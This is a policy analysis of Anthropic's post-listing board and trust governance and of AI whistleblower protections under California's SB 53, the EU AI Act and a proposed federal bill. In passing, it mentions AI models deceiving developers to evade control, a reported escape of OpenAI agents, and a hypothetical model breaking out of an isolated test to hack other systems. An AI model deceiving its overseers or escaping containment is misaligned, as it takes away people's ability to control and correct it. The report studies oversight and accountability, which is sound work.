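Early reports of the prospectus correctly counted four trust-elected directors on a board of seven, but the trustees do not control all four seats equally. The fullest description is in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story. The trustees elect three directors on their own. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders decide those elections with their 50.1%. The trustees nominate the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

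If the trustees' three directors want to halt a new model and the founders' three want to release it, the seventh director decides. The trustees can refuse to nominate anyone they consider careless about safety, and the committee can turn down anyone it considers too cautious, so the seventh seat will probably go to someone both sides find tolerable. Neither side can be sure how that person will vote.

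A long disagreement over the seat would favour the founders. With six directors in office, a proposal fails on a three-three vote, so a split board could neither stop the release nor dismiss the chief executive who had ordered it. The founders can therefore wait for an acceptable candidate, while the trustees have a reason to compromise.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company". The Standard reports that it qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is a founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. She can therefore help decide who fills the seat on which the trustees' majority depends.

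Under the original plan, the trustees would have elected three of the five directors. They had to consult the company about new trustees, but according to the published accounts, they did not need any committee's consent to choose directors. They still elect three directors by themselves, but three is no longer a majority of the board.

### Stopping a release and removing the chief executive

Anthropic's chief executive and his managers can withhold a model, and the board can instruct them to do so, but the trustees cannot order it. Anthropic told investors that it had limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. Management exercised restraint in both cases, but neither shows what would happen if managers wanted to release a model and the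 directors chosen by the trustees disagreed.

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei either, and have to work through the directors. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust would not be able to remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it gained its full powers (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

If the trustees came to believe that Dario Amodei had hidden a dangerous test result, they could demand the documents and show them to the three directors they control. Those directors could propose dismissing him, but they would need a fourth vote. That vote would most likely have to come from the seventh director, because Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three seats that the other shareholders fill. If the seventh director refused, the trustees could not appoint a replacement without the nominating committee.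 Daniela Amodei might recuse herself from a decision about her brother's job, but the trustees could not make her. If the board did dismiss him as chief executive, the founders could still keep him on as a director.

The founders could lose this conflict if the seventh director sided with the trustees' three directors. The board would then have a majority for delay, and the founders could not use their 50.1% to replace those four. They would have to persuade the seventh director, or try to change the trust with the employees' help. The trustees therefore have a real chance of stopping a dangerous release if they can convince the seventh director, whom the founders also found acceptable. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) called it unclear what would happen if the trustees' majority tried to correct founders who had lost their devotion to safety.

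Money will also affect any decision to pause a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and must pay almost $70 billion of this within a year. But it had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing brought in more, so it could afford to delay one model for a few months. A long pause would be much harder, because the payments would continue while competitors took its customers.

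Personal wealth is another source of pressure. At the offer price, Dario Amodei's shares and options were worth up to $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, which would leave him with about $4 billion. A founder who is unsure whether a model is safe therefore has a large financial reason to hope that it is, and the trustees do not. This is a good argument for giving the trustees a say, though it doesn't show that they would judge the technical evidence better.

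### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter think that trustees of this kind may intervene too much and cause "double trouble", hurting investors and setting back the mission. Their paper, which came out six months before the listing, studies "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can overrule investors for the sake of a company's mission. Such guardians cannot profit from doing the job well, and nobody outside their group can hold them to account. The usual criticism is instead that they will give in to commercial pressure.

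Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to a separate board of independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finances. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

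In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to announce that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents boycotted Unilever, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and its market value fell by billions of dollars, much more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, which left the board unable to stop the sales.

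Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman put investors at risk and ended with most of the directors leaving. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic may have avoided a similar crisis because its investors could dismiss the trustees. They call the supermajority clause a "kill switch" and concede that it also makes the trustees less able to protect the public.

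Two companies are very few to generalise from, as the paper partly acknowledges, and OpenAI is a doubtful example. WilmerHale's review attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concern about product safety, and an ordinary board might also have dismissed a chief executive it no longer trusted.

The Ben & Jerry's case also supports a narrower conclusion than the one Fried and Reiter draw, which is that the danger to the mission came largely from dividing power. The directors could start the dispute, but they failed because Unilever had the operational and financial powers needed to win it. If the directors had controlled the whole company, they would still have cost investors a great deal, but they could have stopped the sales. Anthropic also divides power, between trustees who elect directors and founders who run the business, so a kill switch does not remove the risk that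 the trustees will lose a public fight.

Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board disagreed about politics. Anthropic's founders and trustees, however, both claim to be serving humanity and are more likely to disagree about facts, such as how dangerous a model is or whether a delay would merely let a less careful company overtake them. Fried and Reiter raise the second possibility, arguing that if only one or two developers have guardians, competitors will take up whatever profitable opportunities those developers give up.

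### How much the trustees can do

The trust's designers wanted the trustees to influence rare decisions with very large consequences, and did not expect them to manage Anthropic. The design gives trustees this influence by making most of the directors answer to someone other than investors. In Anthropic's example, these directors could insist that managers test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. On this view, the trustees' inability to dismiss the chief executive themselves is a strength, because the decision is left to directors, who know the company and have to consider its stockholders.

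When worried investors and customers called Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, in November 2023, he relied on the company's differences from OpenAI. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he told them what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was planning the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there. She was probably right about the original design, since three trust-elected directors out of five could have dismissed Amodei by themselves. The board that Anthropic listed with makes this considerably less likely, but in doing so weakens the trustees.

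Critics of the trust start from this weakness. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trustees to take over only after that. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. The backgrounds of Bernanke, Fontaine and Shah give this view some support, because economics, foreign policy and global health do not prepare anyone to judge a technical argument about whether a model is hiding its abilities. Trustees can hire or consult experts, but they have to recognize when they need to.

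Fried has said that the listing "watered down" the trust's authority. The change from appointing three of five directors to appointing three of seven, plus one who needs the founders' approval, supports him. The trust's directors can be outvoted on the most important questions. The trust still has some power, because its three appointees can see the board's papers, question managers and vote, and it can stop the founders from filling the seventh seat with an ally.

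Outside investors may have lost power as well. Fried and Reiter valued the kill switch because it let investors remove guardians who were costing them too much. If the founders and employees now hold the decisive votes, a pension fund with billions of dollars in Class A shares can do little about either the trustees or the founders. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when public benefit is costly. Anthropic's founders will mostly decide how it responds, although the trust was supposed to check the company's leaders as well as its investors.

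### The trustees and Anthropic's staff

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The trust was meant to influence decisions of this kind. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, so the trustees probably knew about the rewrite in advance. It is unclear whether they supported it, objected or asked for changes. Consultation would not have let them block it, and the directors they had chosen did not yet hold a majority on the board.

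The trustees may have more influence over how Anthropic applies the new policy. *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about the prospectus, says they can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. If this is accurate, trustees without technical training could get a second opinion on a report that managers had written about their own model. The board would still decide what to do with the findings.

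An employee who thinks such a report is misleading has no clear way to tell the trustees. Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor Morley and colleagues describe a right for staff to approach the trustees, or a duty on the trustees to listen. The trustees have a right to ask the company for information, but this does not obviously permit a researcher to send them confidential test results unasked. That might be safe if company policy allowed it, but otherwise she would be disclosing secrets to people who don't work for Anthropic.

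This is a significant gap, because trustees can only request documents that they have reason to think exist. A researcher could tell a trustee which test to ask about without handing over the results, and the trustee could then get the details from the company through the existing agreement. Anthropic could allow this without changing the trust's powers, by telling staff that they may contact the trustees in confidence and forbidding retaliation against those who do. This would also make the trustees less dependent on the managers they are supposed to check.

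The listing gives staff a little more independence. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and for most holders the remaining restrictions last no more than 180 days. An engineer with $4 million in vested shares could sell $400,000 worth that day, without waiting for a tender offer.

Some employees also now own enough stock to sue the directors over the public benefit. Delaware's threshold is $2 million, which was about 24,100 shares at the offer price. These employees are more likely than most shareholders to know how the directors reached a decision, but their confidentiality agreements may limit the evidence they can use.

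## Whistleblower protections in force in California and the European Union

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most powerful AI models from using confidentiality agreements or the threat of dismissal to stop certain employees from reporting a possible catastrophe. On 2 August 2026, the European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. The EU rules protect almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, whereas SB 53 protects only a limited group of staff. However, SB 53 covers warnings about some dangers that break no law, while the EU rules cover only reports of breaches of EU law.

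### The companies and employees SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers". A company becomes one when it starts training a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must set up an anonymous reporting channel.

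Outsiders often can't tell which companies have passed the computing threshold. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February very likely made xAI a large developer too, because affiliates' revenue counts. Once a company qualifies as a frontier developer, its staff can also report dangers from its smaller models, since the whistleblower provisions refer to foundation models of any size.

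The protection for reporting dangers belongs only to "covered employees", whom the law defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident can be any of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death, injury or loss of property;
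- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A court could read this definition broadly or narrowly. LawAI points out that it might cover everyone who works on information security, because they protect the model weights, but that a strict judge might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. An engineer who speeds up training and happens to see an alarming test result is probably not covered under either reading. Contractors are not covered either, although developers often hire them to test models for weaknesses.

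San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, found in a December 2025 investigation that earlier drafts of the bill covered contractors, board members and every employee, until amendments in early September removed most of them. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He said that if too many people had these protections, more of them would use them unfairly, and that the developers' concern for their trade secrets deserved to be taken seriously.

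The law lets employees take secrets only to officials and people inside the company, not to newspapers, which weakens Gandhi's argument about secrets. LawAI defends the narrow definition better by arguing that the people responsible for these risks are best placed to judge them. But officials can give more weight to an expert's report without the law allowing a company to fire anyone else who makes one.

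### What the employee must believe

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals either a breach of SB 53's other rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, arising from a catastrophic risk. As well as threatening more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such a risk must involve a model doing one of the following:

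- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some very large dangers. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example might not count even if they could cause $5 billion in damage, because LawAI reads the law as excluding attacks that a person directs. A lawyer could argue that an attacker who types one instruction and leaves the model to work alone exercises no meaningful oversight, but the researcher would risk her job by relying on that argument.

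The single-incident requirement causes a similar problem, because a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths, one at a time and in different places, might never pose a "catastrophic risk". The law also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. Even when the law covers a type of danger, few researchers could say with confidence whether it threatens 40 people or 60. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting, which seems likely.

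Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and can report a breach of the act that has harmed nobody. San Francisco Public Press misread the statute when it reported that, outside the catastrophic scenario, employees have protection only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not when they can report. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe, although one critic told the newspaper that a whistleblower would have to "demonstrably prove" the scale of the damage.

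In the Hugging Face attack, for example, a safety engineer at OpenAI might have wanted to tell the state about the suspicious activity that staff noticed on 27 June 2026. The listed kinds of conduct include AI agents evading their developer's control, but she would have needed reasonable grounds to think that the result could be a catastrophe large enough to meet the law's threshold. She might have had an easier case if OpenAI was not following its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with theirs.

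### Permitted recipients and forbidden contracts

SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The provisions do not protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency. They also omit the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though it receives the companies' own reports of critical safety incidents.

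SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these disclosures. A confidentiality clause therefore could not stop a safety researcher from showing test results to the attorney general. The rule does not cover a clause that only bans public criticism, so Kokotajlo would have faced much the same choice over OpenAI's exit agreement if the law had been in force in 2024.

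The law does not mention vested equity, but it forbids retaliation without listing the forms it can take. Taking back a researcher's shares because she had written to the attorney general would very probably qualify. The law's sentence about lost equity value concerns the definition of damage, and means that a $1 billion fall in a company's market value is not itself a catastrophe. San Francisco Public Press misread it as stopping whistleblowers from suing over a fall in the share price.

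Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting notices at work or by writing to them at least once a year. Luskin (2025) welcomed this part of the law but criticized the rest in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

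OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that management had kept them uninformed, a problem the quarterly rule addresses. Under SB 53, a report that the chief executive had misled colleagues about a safety review would have to reach the other directors without going through him, if it alleged a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

Anonymity is harder to guarantee. If only six people worked on a test, a detailed report about it will narrow the search to those six, and LawAI found no explicit ban on trying to identify the author. The law also does not specify who should run the channel, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

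SB 53 lets an employee use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion and her manager discovers who she is, she may have no claim under SB 53.

### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for making a report, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Suppose a researcher writes to the attorney general and her company dismisses her a month later, citing missed deadlines. She must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though it need not be the only one. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. It will struggle to prove this if colleagues who missed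 as many deadlines kept their jobs.

She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop or reverse the retaliation while the case continues. This could help her more than damages several years later. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak if the court did nothing. The order stays in force during an appeal.

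The financial penalties for retaliation are small. A large developer that breaches SB 53's publishing and reporting rules risks up to $1 million per violation, but that provision does not cover retaliation. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, sets the penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee (Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101* reproduces the relevant text). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue. The stronger deterrent is a lawsuit for damages, in which a court may also order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees. SB 53 does not offer whistleblowers rewards like those the SEC pays.

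### What California's general law adds

SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact, so employees whom SB 53 does not cover can still report illegal conduct under the older law. SB 53 also makes section 1102.5 considerably more useful at AI developers by making more conduct illegal. Even an accountant at a large developer can now report a violation of law if the company fails to report a critical safety incident within the required 15 days, ignores its own safety framework, or breaks SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

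The general law has also become easier for employees to use. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), in 2020 the legislature gave employees who win their cases a right to recover legal fees, and in 2022 the state's Supreme Court confirmed that the more favourable rules on proof apply. A law firm's guide, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, explains that since 2024 the law has presumed retaliation when an employer acts against someone soon after a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

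Devin Kim is suing xAI under section 1102.5. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in June, alleges that he repeatedly warned managers that the chatbot Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons and was biased against some racial groups. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly answered that "AI safety is useless". Kim says he was due to present his concerns to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025, and that Ba dismissed him on the 15th after making and withdrawing several false accusations. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

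xAI dismissed Kim two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. He therefore has to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting illegal conduct, and his complaint cites laws on weapons, consumer protection and internet regulation for this purpose. If the same thing happened today, he could argue that help with biological weapons is a catastrophic risk whether or not it breaks another law. But his main job was leading the team that built xAI's research tools, so the company could reply that he was not a covered employee.

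### The European rules

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, to reports of infringements of the Act. Protection against retaliation for such reports began on 2 August 2026.

On the same day, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A European whistleblower therefore reports to an authority that can impose much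 larger penalties than SB 53 allows.

The Directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law. In practice, this limit excludes fewer dangers than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A researcher who thinks her company has ignored a dangerous test result can often report a breach of those duties without having to estimate how many people might die.

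She may report to her employer first or go straight to the competent authority. Member states must encourage internal reporting where the employer can deal with the breach and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation, but they cannot make it compulsory. Disclosure to the public is mainly a last resort. The Directive protects it in three situations:

- she has reported to an authority, and no one has taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months;
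- she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest;
- she reasonably believes that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or has little prospect of success.

SB 53 has no equivalent to the Directive's protection for public disclosure. The Right to Warn letter did not say who decides whether other reporting routes have failed. The Directive sets a deadline for responding to a report, and if the employer retaliates, a court can decide any remaining dispute about whether those routes had failed.

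According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online guide to the Act, the Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees. The Directive's text also includes former staff, job applicants, shareholders and directors, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. California's law omits relatives, which LawAI considers a serious weakness in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. Once a European whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted on other, justified grounds.

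### Staff of American companies

An American developer that offers a model in the EU has to obey the AI Act, but the Directive doesn't protect all its staff. The Directive takes effect through the employment laws of the member states, which usually apply to people who work in those states. A researcher at an American company's subsidiary in Dublin or Paris can therefore rely on it once national law covers the AI Act, which may happen late in some states, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A colleague in San Francisco with a California contract very probably can't rely on it, even if she reports the same breach. Staff in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, have to rely on British law.

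One of Kim's allegations illustrates a gap in these protections. He claims that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that EU law required, and that Musk had to intervene. An employee in Palo Alto who saw something similar today could report it to the AI Office. But section 1102.5 covers violations of American law, and SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among the recipients of protected reports. Unless the conduct also broke an American law and she reported it to an American authority or within the company, she might have no protection in California or the EU.

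Whistleblowers can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through an online tool that accepts reports in any official EU language and any relevant format. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* describes encrypted messages through which they can answer further questions without giving their names. The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether the matter is within its powers, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It should then report what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

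Since July 2026 the office's powers have covered AI systems as well as the models themselves. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the office is responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those within the largest online platforms and search engines. An employee with concerns about a chatbot or the model behind it can therefore usually write to the same office.

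### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 in several respects, but New York will rely on its existing employment law to protect AI whistleblowers, as San Francisco Public Press reported. Staff there may be better off, because that law protects contractors and covers reports of dangers that break no law. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough to qualify.

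Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315. *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 but mentions whistleblower protections only for Connecticut. This suggests, but does not prove, that SB 315 adds none. Employees in Illinois can in any case use the state's general whistleblower law, which also covers dangers that break no law.

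Most staff at the leading developers work in California and cannot choose New York's rules. A proposed federal law could give them similar protection, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending in November 2026. The federal government may also try to remove the state rules, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI regulations in court.

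### Use and enforcement so far

No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53's whistleblower provisions had become widely known by December 2026. Employees may have used the provisions without the public learning of it, because California exempts their reports from its public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed. It is also unclear whether anyone at an AI developer has relied on the EU's protection, which took effect in August 2026.

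California's attorney general has shown he is willing to sue a frontier developer. In November 2026 Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

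LawAI had criticised SB 53 for sending warnings to an attorney general with no clear mandate to act unless a company had broken the law. Bonta's case partly addresses this criticism, because public nuisance and unfair competition law are broad enough to cover some dangers that no AI statute addresses. If the court accepts his argument, a researcher who reports such a danger will have more reason to expect that the state can act. She may also find it easier to claim protection under section 1102.5, since she could argue that she reported a violation of law.

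## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

SB 53 protects only some AI researchers in California and none in Texas. A federal law could cover them all, but Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for the private sector. It has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but none for AI. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to fill this gap. It had not passed by early December 2026 and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

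### What federal law covers now

The two federal statutes most likely to help AI staff exist to protect investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that this may include staff of publicly traded companies with AI products. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives whistleblowers who suffer retaliation twice their back pay. It applies at private companies too, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

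In 2010, Dodd-Frank also extended Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of listed companies' subsidiaries. The Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). In 2014, the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

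Anthropic's staff therefore gained a new protection when the company listed in November 2026, and OpenAI's staff will gain it if OpenAI lists. A listed company must regularly describe its business and risks to investors. An employee who reasonably believes that one of these descriptions conceals a failed safety test is protected if she reports it as a deception of shareholders, even if she tells only her manager and not the SEC. But she has no deception to report if the company has described the danger to investors truthfully.

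### What the bill would protect

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for their work. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a start-up or a hospital as well as to OpenAI. It protects people who report conduct that they reasonably believe to be one of the following:

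- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security;
- a lapse in security that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, by theft or other means.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. A warning that a model could kill five people might well qualify if the employee could explain how, but a general fear that the company is moving too fast probably would not.

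The employee could report to the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Within the company, she could report to a supervisor or to someone working there who she reasonably believes can deal with the problem. It is doubtful whether this includes Anthropic's trustees or Zico Kolter at OpenAI, since it is not clear that any of them works for the company that employs her. The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists.

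If a company retaliated against a whistleblower, she would complain to the Labor Department under rules that Congress wrote for the aviation industry. The burden of proof would shift to the employer as it does under SB 53. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial.

Legal 500 describes a six-year period for bringing claims, but the bill applies that limit only to the lawsuit. The aviation rules allow 90 days for the first complaint, and the bill does not replace that deadline. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim.

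An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill offers no reward for reporting. Employees could not sign away their rights under the bill, and employers could not insist on arbitration first. If the bill had been law, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the old exit release could still have sued over retaliation for a protected report, and the evidence would normally have become public.

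### An engineer's warning before a test

Suppose an engineer at an unlisted developer in San Francisco maintains the isolated computers where the company tests its models. A week before a test of a model's hacking skills, she finds a flaw that could let the model reach the internet. She thinks the model might break into other companies' systems and cause $20 million in damage. Her manager says the test will go ahead. She writes to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the company fires her. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example, based on the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, to argue for the bill.

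Current federal law probably doesn't protect her, because she has not reported fraud against investors or written to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, but nobody has committed an offence yet, and CISA is not a law enforcement agency.

SB 53 allows reports to CISA because it is a federal authority. But the engineer may not be a covered employee if her job is to run computers rather than to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Even if she is, $20 million is a fiftieth of the damage the law requires for a catastrophic risk. She would have a better case if the company were a large developer whose published safety framework promised isolated tests, because she could then report a breach of SB 53 itself. California's general whistleblower law could protect that report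 whatever her job.

The bill would cover her regardless of her duties, and it sets no minimum for the damage. Her warning is specific because it identifies the flaw, the model and the date. She would still have to persuade a court that she reasonably saw a substantial danger to public safety or national security, which would be easier if the model could reach a hospital or a power company. Her manager's refusal would help her by giving her grounds to believe that the company failed to respond. If she had gone straight to CISA, the company could argue that it never had the chance to respond.

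She might avoid both difficulties by reporting a security lapse. A flaw that lets a model out may also let someone take a copy of it, and the bill protects reports of such lapses even if there is no wider danger or failure to respond.

The table shows how the likely answers change with the facts. The California column includes the general whistleblower law.

| Change to the example | Federal law now | California law | The bill |
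|---|---|---|---|
| None | No protection | No protection | Probably protected |
| She tells CISA before anyone at work | No protection | No protection | Uncertain, unless someone could steal the model through the flaw |
| She has good reason to expect over $1 billion in damage from one escape | No protection | Protected if she is a covered employee | Probably protected |
| The company is a large developer and its framework promises isolated tests | No protection | Probably protected | Probably protected |
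| The company is listed and has told investors that its tests are isolated | Possibly protected, if she reports a deception of shareholders | Possibly protected, for the same reason | Probably protected |
| She is a contractor | No protection | No protection | Probably protected |

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could use any token response as a defence. This somewhat overstates the whistleblower's burden, because she needs only to reasonably believe both. But the phrase has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law. If the manager had promised to "monitor the test closely", the engineer would have a week to decide whether that was appropriate, and could lose her job if a court later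 disagreed.

### What critics would add

The bill prevents a company from using a contract to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but it does not penalise the company for writing a contract that discourages employees from reporting. This is a serious omission. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as evidence that even unenforceable confidentiality agreements deter people from reporting. Senator Grassley's office gives the same deterrent effect as a reason for the bill in *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*.

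Gitau and colleagues propose copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and forbidding any agreement that an employee could reasonably understand as restricting a protected report. An honest employer could comply by adding a sentence to its contracts. Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation of the act, or up to $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

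Neither change would have given Daniel Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted in 2024 to criticise OpenAI in public. That would also require Congress to accept a separate proposal from Gitau and colleagues to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. They concede that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States.

The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, but AI developers also rely on outside testers they do not pay, such as academics and staff of independent organisations. If a nonprofit's researcher told a regulator that a developer had misreported her test results, the bill would stop the nonprofit from dismissing her for it, but it would not stop the developer from cutting off her access to its models. An unpaid academic would have no protection.

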